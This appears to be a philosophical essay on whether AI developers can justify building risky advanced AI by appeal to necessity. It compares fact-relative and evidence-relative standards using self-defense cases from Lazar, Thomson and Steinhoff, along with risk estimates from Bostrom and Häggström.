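# Judging whether risky AI development is necessary: the facts, the evidence and disputed risk estimates

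## What a claim of necessity compares, and the standpoints from which it can be judged

People claim necessity to justify causing or risking harm, arguing that it prevented something worse. Every such claim depends on the necessity condition, under which a person may impose a harm or a risk only if no less harmful alternative would do well enough. These claims appear in the criminal law of self-defense, the laws of war and ordinary moral argument. Philosophers have worked out their terms mostly through invented cases with an attacker, a victim and sometimes a bystander.

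Some people who defend building advanced AI accept that it risks a catastrophe, perhaps one that kills everybody, but argue that not building it leaves humanity facing pandemics, wars and other dangers that AI could help to remove. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that no safe baseline exists. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and the background danger to the whole species seems likely to grow. He compares the decision to that of a heart patient considering a bypass, who may die in surgery but will die before long without it. Bostrom is a philosopher, not a developer, and in this paper he counts only the interests of people now alive. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reasoned similarly in 2023. Aaronson would not halt AI over an extinction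 risk below 2 percent, because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save it from some of them.

A developer who relies on this reasoning has to show both that the other dangers are real and that the risk from building compares well with the risks of the alternatives.

### From least harm to a comparison of risks

A harm is proportionate if it does enough good to be justified compared with doing no harm. It is necessary only if it is also justified compared with the agent's other options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), killing an attacker is proportionate but unnecessary when breaking his arm would stop him.

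In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar (2012) says that philosophers have neglected the necessity condition, and he tries to correct the everyday version of it. That version counts a defensive harm as necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by doing less harm to the attacker. So a man who can save his life either by killing his attacker or by breaking her leg must break her leg.

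This counts only harm to the attacker. Suppose that a shot at her arm and a shot at her leg would hurt her equally, but the shot at the leg might also hit a bystander. Aiming at the leg is clearly unnecessary, so harm to third parties has to count. But it cannot count equally with harm to the attacker. If the arm shot did slightly more harm in total, all of it to the attacker, simply adding up the harms would require the defender to aim at the leg and endanger the bystander. Lazar therefore counts morally weighted harm, meaning harm weighted by the strength of the victim's moral claim against suffering it. Because defenders seldom know exactly what their actions will do, he also counts risks of such harm.

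The phrase "avert the threat" still poses a difficulty, because options differ in how likely they are to work. Suppose disarming the attacker, which breaks her rib, has a 0.5 chance of saving the defender, while shooting her dead has a 0.9 chance. If any chance of success is enough for an option to count as averting the threat, the defender must disarm her, even if the chance of that working were only 0.1. If he may instead insist on the best proportionate chance he can get, he may shoot her even if disarming her had a 0.85 chance, killing her rather than breaking her rib to improve his chance by 0.05. Lazar found that any threshold in between faces the same sort of counterexample.

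So he gave up thresholds and compared the options in pairs. For any harmful option and any less harmful one, a judge works out how much more morally weighted harm the harsher option risks, and how much more harm it spares the people under threat. The harsher option is necessary only if the extra protection justifies the extra risk when compared with every less harmful option.

Lazar illustrates this by writing each option as two numbers, the morally weighted risk it inflicts and the morally weighted risk it averts. Given a choice between [10, 10] and [11, 10], the defender may not choose [11, 10], because the extra unit inflicted averts nothing more. Given [10, 10] and [15, 14], the second option inflicts five more units to avert four more, so one unit is again superfluous. Both rejected options inflict more than they avert, so on Lazar's reckoning they would be disproportionate too. In a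 choice between [4, 10] and [9, 12], only necessity rules out the second option. Inflicting 9 to avert 12 would be acceptable if it were the only way to act, but compared with [4, 10] it inflicts five more units to avert two more.

Bostrom's calculations show how much can depend on which options are compared. He first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, assuming that people now alive have 40 years left on average without it and about 1,400 with it. On those assumptions, an immediate launch raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97 percent. He then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the danger. For many of the higher starting risks, it is then best to delay, typically by less than ten years. An immediate launch can therefore be better than no launch and still be unnecessary, because a delayed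 launch is better than either.

The comparison should include only alternatives that the agent could actually take. If a defender knows no karate, it is irrelevant that a karate chop would harmlessly knock the attacker out. But the alternatives may include saving different people from a different threat. Philosophers once assumed that they included only other ways of saving the same people from the same threat, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case against this. Two runaway trolleys are each heading for a different group of five people, and a bystander has time to divert only one. The first can be diverted only onto a track where it will kill a workman, and the second can be diverted onto an empty track. Diverting the first is the only way to save the five people in its path, yet it seems wrong, because the bystander could save the other five and kill nobody. If that is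 right, a developer who says that AI would reduce deaths from pandemics also has to consider what the same money and talent could do against other dangers.

### Facts, evidence and beliefs

A comparison of risks also needs a standpoint, since the attacker's intentions, the defender's options and the likely results can all look different to someone who knows more. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters*, separated three senses in which an act can be wrong, and an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine sets out his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense, supposing that the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the agent's actual beliefs about those facts were true. And it is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the truth of whatever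 the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe. Judgments of necessity divide in the same way:

- fact-relative necessity depends on all the morally relevant facts, whether or not anyone could have known them;
- evidence-relative necessity depends on what the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe;
- belief-relative necessity depends on what the agent in fact believes, reasonably or not.

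The essay's example is a man who takes candy from a baby to amuse himself, not knowing that the candy is poisoned. He has in fact saved the child's life, but he has behaved badly given what he believed. Judging him by his evidence would give a different result from judging him by his beliefs if he instead meant well, saw a warning on the candy, failed to draw the obvious conclusion and let the baby keep it.

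In Lazar's three cases, judging necessity by the facts gives a different answer from judging it by the evidence. In the first, a defender shoots his attacker dead when he could have pressed a hidden button under his desk to raise an impenetrable barrier, but he has no way of knowing the button exists. In the second, he shoots her in the leg instead of the head, and she bleeds to death from a severed artery, although a bullet in the head would have happened to lodge safely in her skull. In the third, he throws a grenade when he could have shot her without endangering the bystander beside her. By luck, the attacker survives and her body completely shields the bystander.

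On the facts, both killings were unnecessary and the grenade was necessary. The verdicts reverse if we judge by the evidence, because the defender did the least harmful thing he could reasonably identify when he fired, but took a needless risk when he threw the grenade. AI developers could face similar cases. A company might build a dangerous system when a cheap safety technique that nobody had yet thought of would have removed most of the danger. Another might release a system despite worrying results from its own tests and come to no harm.

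A small change to one of the three cases separates belief from evidence, which none of them does as it stands. If a label on the desk identified the button and the defender hadn't bothered to read it, the shooting would be necessary relative to his beliefs but unnecessary relative to his evidence. A developer's sincerity is therefore enough to establish only a belief-relative claim of necessity.

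Lazar prefers the evidence-relative standpoint for most purposes, though he allows that the fact-relative one may be equally valid in principle. On his full definition, a defensive harm is necessary if and only if a reasonable agent with the defender's evidence would judge that, compared with each less harmful alternative, the extra risk is justified by a reduction in risk to the people under threat. He leaves open what makes an agent reasonable and when evidence counts as available.

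Lazar had hoped that talking about risk might let him stay neutral between the standpoints, because probabilities are features of the world on some theories and measures of evidence on others. This did not work for the hidden button, since pressing it risks less harm whether or not anyone knows about it. Lazar also noticed that how risky it is to throw the grenade depends on how the act is described. Throwing grenades is risky in general, but throwing that grenade in exactly that way, at an attacker standing in that spot, was harmless.

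The same problem arises for AI risk, the probability that building advanced AI causes a catastrophe. If the full facts about a system and its surroundings determine how it will behave, then relative to those facts the probability of catastrophe is very close to zero or very close to one, and a figure such as 10 percent describes somebody's evidence. On that view, a developer who offers such a figure is not judging from the fact-relative standpoint.

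Philosophers dispute whether "wrong" has several senses. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine considers whether the word could have one sense while the question varies, such as whether an act is wrong given only what the agent knew, and concludes that nobody can make good sense of "given only". *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* (Kiesewetter, 2012) notes that Parfit held that facts alone supply reasons for action, yet told people to decide by their evidence and beliefs. Kiesewetter doubts that Parfit can explain why verdicts based on evidence and beliefs should matter to anyone. A judge can state which standpoint a verdict uses without settling the vocabulary. It is harder to leave open whether an evidence-relative verdict has authority, because a developer who relies on one needs it to justify the act, not merely to reduce the blame.

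### Why the developer needs a lesser-evil justification

How much a harm counts depends on who suffers it, and a developer is in a worse position than someone defending himself. If a jealous attacker tries to murder a man who can survive only by killing him, the attacker is liable to defensive harm, meaning that because of what he is doing, he has no right against being harmed to stop the threat. He has no grounds for complaint and no claim to compensation.

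In another case, an engineer diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills a workman. The workman has kept his right not to be killed, so if the engineer acts permissibly, he needs a lesser-evil justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this justification holds only if the harm prevented is much greater than the harm done. Many people think that victims of such harm have a claim to compensation.

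People endangered by AI development are in the workman's position. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. Some say the person must be to blame for an unjust threat, while others say the person need only be morally responsible for one, which might include even a careful driver whose car goes out of control. Judith Jarvis Thomson required neither, and held that a person falling helplessly onto someone else could be liable to lethal force. But almost all of the billions of people at risk from AI pose no threat, so they meet none of these tests. A few might, such as a group preparing a biological weapon, but an AI catastrophe would not harm only them.

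A developer could appeal to a broader idea of liability, on which people are liable to any burden they have a duty to bear, such as taxes. Perhaps everyone has a duty to accept some small risk to help protect people from pandemics. The developer would need much more argument to show that everyone has a duty to accept a serious chance of death when a company chooses to impose it.

Jonathan Quong's view of driving looks more promising. He holds that the overall benefits of prudent driving shape people's rights, so that nobody has a right that others stay off the road. But the parallel would hold only if the benefits of AI development already justified its risks, which the developer is still trying to establish.

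The developer's case would be stronger if the people put at risk had consented. Häggström observes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked few or perhaps none of his eight billion fellow humans for permission to risk their lives. He concedes that informed consent, as used in medicine, suits large projects badly, because giving every person a veto would stop any project that affects many people, and he argues for democratic consent instead. Bostrom's heart patient, by contrast, decides about his own operation. The comparison does support the developer in one respect, because the people whom AI endangers are largely the people it might protect, whereas the workman gains nothing from the diversion. That may reduce how large a benefit the developer has to show, but it does not take away anyone's right against the harm.

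Lazar gives extra weight to harm to people who are not liable. He thinks a lesser-evil justification probably has to satisfy his definition of necessity, and that satisfying it may even be enough. But he expects harm to innocent people to satisfy it only when that harm is very slight and the harm averted is very serious. An AI catastrophe would not be slight, so the developer has to argue that a catastrophe is improbable, or that it would be nearly as probable if the developer held back.

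### The four quantities

A developer who claims that building is necessary therefore needs to supply four quantities:

- AI risk if building goes ahead, with a statement of what counts as a catastrophe and by when;
- AI risk under the alternative, which may be slower building, a different kind of system or no building at all;
- averted risk, the reduction in the probability of other catastrophes, such as pandemics or nuclear war, that building brings compared with the same alternative;
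- what others would do in each case, expressed as probabilities where nobody can be sure.

Write r₁ for the AI risk if building goes ahead, r₀ for the AI risk under the alternative, a for the averted risk and w for the additional weight on harm to people who are not liable. If building is the riskier course as far as AI is concerned, and the catastrophes are about equally bad, it passes the comparison only if

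a ≥ w × (r₁ − r₀), with w greater than 1.

Suppose building carries an AI risk of 5 percent, the alternative carries an AI risk of 2 percent, and building cuts other risks by 4 percentage points. A plain sum favors building by one point. If w is 2, the developer needs to avert at least 6 points of other risk but averts only 4. Lazar gives no value for w and thinks no fixed formula governs the trade-off, so the inequality shows only whether increasing each quantity strengthens or weakens the case for building.

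Bostrom's model has counterparts for most of these terms: a chance of catastrophe that falls as safety work advances, and a yearly death rate before and after AI. But most of the benefit in the model comes from curing aging, so his 97 percent threshold doesn't show how much AI risk preventing pandemics or wars could justify.

The estimate of AI risk also has to cover the whole of development. Häggström warns against applying a tolerable level of risk, such as Aaronson's 2 percent, to each release separately. If each release carried an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, the chance of survival would fall below one half after 35 releases.

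Arguments about what others would do are easy to misuse because they affect both sides of the inequality. Suppose rivals will certainly build if a developer holds back, and their systems would carry an AI risk of 6 percent and protect people against pandemics as well as the developer's would. If the developer's system would replace theirs and carry a risk of 5 percent, building it lowers AI risk by one percentage point. But the averted pandemic risk is zero, because people would get the protection either way. The developer can therefore no longer appeal to pandemics, and has to show that its system would be safer than its rivals' systems and would replace them instead of adding to them.

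The available alternatives also depend on what others do. Lazar imagines three people, each facing a separate attacker. Anyone who acts alone can survive only by killing his attacker, but together the three can subdue all the attackers without killing them. Each can propose this joint plan, but none can carry it out alone. If two of them have good evidence that everyone would join in and the third does not, the third may be justified in killing while the other two are not. Lazar holds that if the three form a group of the right kind, for which his model is an army, the group acts wrongly by killing even if every member acts reasonably on his own evidence. Competing AI companies share far less of a common plan than soldiers do, so it is uncertain whether this stricter standard for groups applies to them. Even so, a company that has never asked its rivals to slow down has little basis for claiming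 that joint restraint was impossible.

A developer may have helped to create the situation it cites. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man under attack destroys his own Taser and can then survive only by shooting his attacker dead. Jonas Haeg argues that a culpable attacker cannot complain about the defender's earlier choices, but that those choices make it harder to justify harming a threatener who is not to blame. The people at risk from AI are not threatening anyone, so they seem to have an even stronger complaint against a developer who helped to start a race and then cites the race as the reason it must build.

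## Arguments for judging necessity by the facts

A developer may claim that a rival's plans or a coming pandemic made building risky AI necessary. On the fact-relative view, this claim fails if the developer was wrong about the rival or the pandemic, however reasonable the mistake was. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* names Judith Jarvis Thomson's article "Self-Defense" (1991) as the most prominent statement of this view.

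In one of Thomson's cases, a driver who hates you tries to run you down in a meadow, and you happen to have an antitank gun. She says you may blow up the truck and kill him unless waving the gun and shouting a threat would stop him. She makes this depend on what would stop him and doesn't mention what you have reason to expect. She also separates permission from excuse. Someone with an excuse has acted wrongly but is less at fault, or not at fault at all. So on her account, a defender who kills when a threat would have been enough has at most an excuse.

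### Day's End

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, tests the view on a case called Day's End. B comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hallway. One evening this closes a circuit and, through a series of unpredictable coincidences, releases a small lightning flash in the house next door, which badly burns his neighbor A. Thomson agrees that B is not at fault, but she holds that he ought not to have flipped the switch and that he infringed A's right not to be harmed. He would have been permitted to flip it if doing so had also saved five lives and the burn had been very minor. But saving five lives would not justify a burn that seriously and permanently disabled A.

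Her verdict in an earlier essay, "Imposing Risks", was more divided than her verdict in Day's End, where she condemns the flipping itself. In the essay she imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing a neighbor's death. She claimed that she ought not to have caused the death but that it was permissible to turn on the stove. These claims are hard to combine, since turning on the stove was all she did to cause the death.

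Day's End supports judging by the facts more strongly than Thomson's other well-known example does. In that example, a man named Bloggs has a baby with a fever, thinks very carefully, concludes that a fever should be starved, and starves the baby to death. Thomson says that even if he is blameless, there is no sense of "ought" in which he ought to have done it. This counts against judging Bloggs by his beliefs. But any doctor could have told him that he was wrong, so a judge who goes by the available evidence may also say that he acted wrongly. In Day's End, no inquiry would have warned B, so only a judge who goes by the facts can say that he acted wrongly.

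However, Thomson considers probabilities as well as outcomes. Suppose she kicks A because this will very probably save B's life, but B dies anyway. She admits she knows no good argument either way, but she thinks the kick was permissible because it gave B a large enough "advantage". She measures an advantage by multiplying the increase in the probability of a good by how good it would be. These must be real probabilities, not the agent's estimates, since a gambler can be mistaken about the chance of throwing a six.

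This is hard to reconcile with Day's End. The kick is permissible because it was likely to bring a benefit, even though the benefit never came, yet flipping the switch is wrong because it caused a harm that was extremely unlikely. If the benefit is judged by its probability, Thomson needs to explain why the harm should not be. A developer could exploit this difference by claiming credit for every disaster that AI would probably prevent, but the same reasoning would also hold the developer responsible for every disaster that AI would probably cause.

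### The argument from advice

If someone who knew about the wiring met B at his front door, Thomson points out, it would be weird for them to tell him that he ought not to flip the switch if he hears what they know, but that this won't be true if they keep quiet. In a similar scene in her 1991 article, a pilot asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She says it would be strange to answer that he should look inward and find out what his intention would be.

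1. Someone who asks whether an act is permissible wants a true answer to that question.
2. A good adviser answers by looking for what is the case, such as what the switch will do, and not for what the asker believes.
3. So whether the act is permissible depends on what is the case.

The pilot case does little to support this argument, because someone who judges by evidence can agree that intentions are irrelevant. The case of B is harder to answer. The best reply is that advice changes the asker's evidence. B has no reason to leave the switch alone until the adviser warns him, and the warning gives him a decisive one. An adviser who judges by evidence will therefore tell him exactly what Thomson would. Thomson would still find it odd to say that B may flip the switch if nobody warns him, but much of the oddness comes from a speaker who treats the warning as optional while A is about to be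 seriously burned.

Advisers also have only their own evidence to rely on. Thomson imagines a doctor telling Bloggs that he ought to have given the baby aspirin dissolved in apple juice. Doctors now warn against giving aspirin to feverish children because it is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness. The imaginary doctor knew much more than Bloggs, but not all the facts. Her advice supports judging people by better evidence than they had, which is a weaker conclusion than Thomson wanted.

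### The argument from the victim

Thomson thinks it equally weird to tell B that he will violate A's right if we warn him but not if we stay silent, since A is burned in his house either way.

1. If B knew what the switch would do and flipped it anyway, he would infringe A's right not to be harmed.
2. That right protects A against the burn, and B's ignorance makes the burn no less bad.
3. So B infringes the right whatever he knew.
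4. Infringing a right is permissible only if it does enough good, and a false belief that it will do good does none.
5. So a reasonable but false belief that a harm is necessary does not make the harm permissible.

Thomson defends the third step by asking how A could have a right that B not burn him culpably without having a right that B not burn him at all. She also gives cases of blameless infringement. In one, a manufacturer promises 100 widgets to each of two companies, then finds through no fault of its own that it can make only 100 in time. It has to break one promise, and the company that gets no widgets has still lost something it had a right to.

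Some critics think this makes rights too easy to violate. Thomson has to say that even a person who falls helplessly onto a man and kills him violates the man's right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that a falling stone would then violate his rights too, since a stone also has no right to kill him. Thomson could answer that only moral agents have duties, and that an agent can fail in a duty without choosing to, as when someone forgets a promise to meet a friend for lunch. That answer seems good enough for B, who, unlike the falling person, acted by flipping the switch.

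A more serious reply is that rights may be rights against risk. Perhaps A's right is only that his neighbors not expose him to risks they cannot justify to him. In that case B did not infringe A's right, and A has been terribly unlucky. Quong's view of prudent driving already points this way, as does the work of the legal philosopher John Oberdiek. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Oberdiek rejects "objective" risk because its size depends on how one describes the act, the same problem Lazar had with the grenade. He proposes instead that people have a duty to describe the risks they impose in a way they could justify to others, given the evidence.

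This reply also avoids Thomson's question about culpable burning. A right against unjustified risk does not depend on blame, so Bloggs could violate it while doing his honest best. The drawback is that A has no complaint about a burn that ruins his life. The advantage is that people have a complaint against a company that unjustifiably risks their lives, even if no one is harmed. They would lack that complaint if their only right were against the harm itself.

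Thomson's explanation of the trolley case also relies on probability. Suppose six workmen draw lots for their places, with five going to the main track and one to the side track. Before the draw, each has a five-in-six chance of surviving if a bystander will turn the trolley, and a one-in-six chance if he will not. Thomson thinks the bystander may turn it because, that morning, his doing so was to the advantage of all six. A developer could likewise say that building AI improves everybody's chances. But building AI would have to actually improve them, and a developer's estimate that it does is not enough.

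### The argument from inquiry

People who are unsure whether they need to harm someone try to find out. Bloggs was trying to find out what would help his baby, and he would have been horrified to learn he was wrong.

1. A conscientious person who is unsure whether a harm is necessary looks for more evidence.
2. If the answer depended only on the evidence she already had, she could work it out from that evidence and would have no reason to look further.
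3. So the answer she is looking for depends on the facts.

The second premise is the weak one, because the value of information explains why she looks. Suppose that a woman is pointing what may be a toy gun at a man, and his evidence makes it 80 percent likely to be a toy. Breaking her arm is certain to stop her and does 10 units of harm. Doing nothing leads to no harm if the gun is a toy and 100 units if it is real, so the expected harm is 20 units. If those are his only options, he should break her arm. Now suppose that he can also take a closer look, which does 1 unit of harm, and find out for certain. He will then have to break her arm only if the gun is real, which is 20 percent likely, so the expected harm falls to 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 3 units. His present evidence is therefore enough to explain why he should look, without appeal to any fact he has yet to discover.

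The fact-relative view has some trouble explaining when people ought to investigate. If what a person ought to do depends on how things will turn out, she ought to investigate only when doing so would lead her to act better, and not when she would happen to make the right choice anyway. If a company skipped its safety tests and released a system that happened to be harmless, the tests could not have improved the result, but most people would say that the company ought to have run them.

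### Christopher's critique

Criminal lawyers have long disputed whether a defender who makes a mistake is justified or merely excused, as Russell Christopher noted in an early article on the objective theory of justification. In 1998 he published two more articles on self-defense, one of them a reply to Thomson. His main objection to purely objective accounts is that they lead to logical contradictions.

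A symmetrical case shows how Thomson's account could produce a contradiction. Two men are about to shoot each other dead at the same moment, and neither knows of the other's plan. Thomson holds that a person who is about to violate someone's right not to be killed lacks that right himself. If both men have the right, then each is about to violate the other's, so both lack it. But if both lack it, then neither is about to violate a right, so neither has lost his own. The contradiction disappears if only one of them has the right, but the facts give no reason to pick one. Thomson can usually point to who attacked first. The driver in the meadow, for example, may not shoot back, because he lost his right by driving at you. Here nobody attacked first. A judge who thinks that knowledge matters can simply say that neither man is justified, because neither knows that he is under attack.

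Philosophers who reject Thomson's view disagree about how much Christopher proved. Lazar calls the critique compelling. Uwe Steinhoff, who also rejects purely objective accounts, finds Christopher's arguments ingenious but open to severe doubts, and prefers not to rely on them. The case of the two men is a problem for Thomson's explanation of why defenders may kill, but it is less clearly a problem for fact-relative views of necessity in general, since someone could judge necessity by the facts and explain the loss of rights differently.

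### Agents who are right by luck

Thomson accepts that people can do the right thing by accident. In her example, Alfred wants his dying wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may give it to her, because she needs it to live, but he is gravely at fault if he does so to kill her. In her view, whether someone would be at fault for an act has no bearing on whether the act is permissible.

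English judges took a different view in *R v Dadson* (1850). Dadson, a constable guarding a wood, shot and wounded a man who was running away with stolen timber. The law allowed a constable to shoot an escaping felon, and the thief's earlier convictions made him one, but Dadson did not know about them. The court upheld Dadson's conviction. Under what lawyers now call the "Dadson principle", force is justified only if the person using it knows of, or believes in, the circumstances that justify it. The case concerned an arrest, not self-defense, and a court's decision cannot settle a moral question, but Steinhoff reports that most Western legal systems require some mental element of this kind.

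Steinhoff's own example is harsher than the Alfred case. Jill shoots Earl dead in a restaurant because she dislikes his nose, unaware that he was about to murder an innocent man there and that shooting him was the only way to stop it. Some defenders of the objective view say that the killing was justified but that Jill can still be punished for attempted murder. Steinhoff replies that they cannot explain what she is guilty of, because if morality forbade acting as recklessly as she did, her act would be impermissible, which they deny.

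Thomson could answer that a bad intention is a fault in Jill, whatever her act achieves. That works well enough for Alfred, because the only question is whether his wife should get the medicine. It works less well for someone who claims to have been justified. An informed onlooker might well be glad that Jill fired, but would not accept Earl's plan as a defense if she learned about it only later. A developer that pleads necessity is defending its own conduct, so it is in Jill's position, not that of Alfred's wife.

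Steinhoff argues from this for a knowledge requirement, under which a defender must know that he faces an attack. Morality has to guide action, and if it protects innocent people it cannot leave their safety to luck. It must therefore require people to take reasonable precautions, and a person who takes them acts on a justified belief. The belief must also be true, because someone who shoots an innocent man on a justified but false belief has still violated his rights. On this view, the rules about which means are necessary must also be ones the defender could know how to follow, which excludes the hidden button under the desk.

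This keeps half of Thomson's view. A developer could not claim to have been justified by preventing a pandemic that nobody had foreseen, or by having good evidence of a pandemic that was never coming. The requirement is harder to apply when the danger was a matter of chance, because Steinhoff's test was made for attacks, which either are happening or are not. If a developer had good evidence of a 3 percent risk of an engineered pandemic, and no pandemic came, its belief about the risk may have been true even though there was nothing to avert.

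### What the facts would say about a developer

Suppose that a developer must either build now or hold back. If building goes wrong, it causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. If it goes well, it does no harm and prevents any other disaster that was on its way, which nothing else would have prevented. Suppose also that the two catastrophes would be equally bad. There are then four possibilities, with these fact-relative verdicts:

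| | Another disaster would have struck | No other disaster would have struck |
|---|---|---|
| **Building now goes wrong** | Not justified: the developer averts one catastrophe by causing another | Not justified: the developer causes a catastrophe and averts nothing |
| **Building now goes well** | Permissible and necessary: the developer averts a disaster and harms nobody | Permissible, because it harms nobody, but not necessary, because there was nothing to avert |

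In the top-left case, building the AI causes one catastrophe to prevent another. Building fails the comparison because harm to people who are not liable gets extra weight. It could pass only if the other catastrophe would have been much worse, and it is hard to see what could be much worse than an AI catastrophe that kills everybody.

So on these assumptions, whether building was permissible depends entirely on whether it went wrong. The other disaster affects only whether building was needed, and so whether holding back would have been a terrible mistake. Yet a developer that claims necessity appeals mainly to the risk that building averts, and that risk can help to justify building only if the judge is weighing probabilities.

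Even the bottom left verdict depends on what other people would have done. *Necessity and Other-Defence* considers a driver whose out-of-control car is about to kill a pedestrian. The pedestrian can save himself only by blowing up the car, but a rescuer is about to puncture its tires, which would only injure the driver. Judged by the facts, the pedestrian does not need to kill the driver and may not do so. Judged by the evidence, he may if he cannot know that the rescuer will act. Similarly, if a vaccine program would have stopped the pandemic anyway, the developer's system was not necessary, whether or not anyone at the company could have known about the program.

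Nobody can know beforehand which of the four possibilities will turn out to be true, so a developer can only give each a probability. If building has a 5 percent chance of going wrong, and another disaster independently has a 10 percent chance of happening, the probabilities are 0.5 and 4.5 percent in the top row and 9.5 and 85.5 percent in the bottom row. The developer could truthfully say that building is 95 percent likely to be permissible on the facts. But even if the chance of catastrophe were 49 percent, it could still say that building was more likely than not to be permissible. The table doesn't show whether a 5 percent chance is too high. To decide that, the developer has to compare the sizes of the risks on the evidence it has.

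Waiting for the outcome reveals only some of the facts needed to judge necessity. If the developer builds the AI and all goes well, nobody learns whether a pandemic would have happened otherwise, so it remains uncertain whether building was necessary or merely harmless. If the developer holds back, people may find out whether a disaster such as a pandemic strikes, but not whether building would have gone wrong.

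## Arguments for judging necessity by the evidence

If necessity depends on all the facts, even a plain case of self-defense is hard to justify. Suppose a woman shoots dead a man who is about to kill her, and she knows of no other way to stop him. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar points out that whenever it is possible to shoot an attacker dead, it is almost always possible to disable him instead with a shot in the right place and at the right angle. On this view, the possibility of such a shot makes the killing unnecessary, even though the woman has no idea how to aim it. Killing in self-defense or in war would then almost never be permissible. Lazar calls this "a very short route to pacifism", and he thinks that people who reject pacifism for other reasons must be interested mainly in evidence-relative necessity.

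This argument will not persuade a pacifist. It also does not refute the fact-relative standard, because someone who judges by the facts can say that the woman acted wrongly but has an excuse. Lazar acknowledges that reply, but answers that people who study self-defense and war want to know when killing is justified, and having an excuse does not make it justified.

The reply has another weakness. People who do wrong blamelessly are usually mistaken about something, like Thomson's B, who did not know what his light switch would do, but the woman need not be mistaken at all. Ferzan, in a review of Uwe Steinhoff's *Self-Defense, Necessity, and Punishment*, notes that such a defender recognizes her way as the best she can do with what she knows, but does not believe it is the best way. So the excuse would have to cover someone who knows, as she fires, that she is doing wrong. Lazar thinks the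 killing is still necessary on her evidence, because she knows only that some gentler method exists, and not what it is.

The fact-relative standard may also protect attackers too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, hold that a person is liable only to the least harmful means of stopping him. If an unknown gentler means always exists, then nearly every attacker keeps his right not to be killed, and he may even seem entitled to fight back against his victim. McMahan tries to avoid this conclusion by arguing that the attacker is more responsible for the fact that somebody must be harmed. But the victim is also partly responsible, because she makes a choice that is wrong on the fact-relative view.

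### Options that the agent could not know about

A fact-relative judge could answer that the perfect shot was never available. A man who doesn't know the combination to a safe can turn the dial to any number, so he is physically able to enter the right combination. But it would be odd to tell him that he can open the safe, because he cannot set out to open it and expect to succeed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a hidden trapdoor similarly. A man with no evidence of the trapdoor cannot rely on escaping through it, just as a man who knows no karate cannot rely on a karate chop. The first man lacks information rather than a skill, but he still cannot use the gentler option to save himself. How hard he should have looked for a trapdoor is a separate question.

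Steinhoff (2020), in *The indispensable mental element of justification*, argues that someone who judges necessity purely by the facts can't give this answer, because on that view "can" has to mean what a person is physically able to do, whatever she knows. His most extreme example is a war against an aggressive dictator. Somebody could telephone the dictator and recite where his bunkers are, where he was yesterday and what he ate, until he was frightened enough to negotiate. Anybody is physically able to say those words, even though nobody has the information, so on the facts the war is unnecessary.

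One critic objected that this would be luck, not ability, like a machine tossing a hundred heads in a row. Steinhoff replied that a gambler who knew the next hundred tosses could call them correctly and make a fortune. The gambler and the caller lack knowledge, which the fact-relative view was supposed to make irrelevant.

Another proposal is that people's options include only acts they know how to do. Steinhoff answers that doing nothing is still an option. If a man knows no way of stopping an apple thief except killing him, he must let the thief go, and by the same reasoning a country under attack must not fight under a fact-relative morality. This answer seems to overlook that a judge could leave unknown means out of the comparison, and fighting might then count as necessary. But she would be choosing which options to compare by what the agent knew, so she would no longer be judging purely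 by the facts.

### Steinhoff's mixed view

Steinhoff makes a similar distinction. He applies his knowledge requirement to the attack itself, but judges whether the defender's means are necessary by how they would look to a reasonable person in the defender's situation. The defender must choose one of the mildest means that promise "a safe, instant and conclusive defense" or, if none do, one of the mildest that promise the best achievable results. He may choose milder means and accept more danger to himself, but he doesn't have to.

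Three cases separate this view from the others. In the first, a defender shoots his attacker because he does not know about the hidden button. In the second, Jill kills Earl out of spite, unaware that he is about to commit murder. Suppose that nothing gentler would have stopped him. In the third, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a homeowner has heard that a murderer has escaped from prison. When the murderer's innocent identical twin comes to her door to ask for a telephone, she mistakes him for the murderer and aims her shotgun at him. Suppose that she fires, and that her evidence made this reasonable.

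| | Judged by the facts | Judged by the evidence | Steinhoff's mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The hidden button** | Not justified | Justified | Justified |
| **The innocent twin** | Not justified | Justified | Not justified, because there was no attack |
| **Jill and Earl** | Justified | Not justified | Not justified, because Jill did not know of the attack |

The mixed view fits common reactions to all three cases, but the line it draws needs a defense. The homeowner and the man at the desk both did what their evidence supported, and both killed someone whose death was unnecessary given the full facts. Steinhoff says the twin never lost his right to life, and a reasonable belief cannot take it away. He also thinks a culpable attacker loses his right even against some unnecessary force. This explains why the twin is wronged and the attacker is not. This explanation works less well for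 a blameless attacker, such as a man who has been secretly drugged, because according to Steinhoff's *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition* (2015), such a man loses only his right against necessary force.

Steinhoff intends his rule to be harsh on attackers. He adapts it from German law and bases it on a duty to take fair precautions against harming innocent people, since a defender can never be sure that the other person is guilty. An AI developer cannot justify the same harshness, because almost everyone it endangers is innocent. Steinhoff does add that lesser-evil justifications also combine conditions about the facts with conditions about what the agent knows. The natural way to apply this to a developer is to require that the danger it cites be real and its choice of means be reasonable.

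### Choosing what is known not to be best

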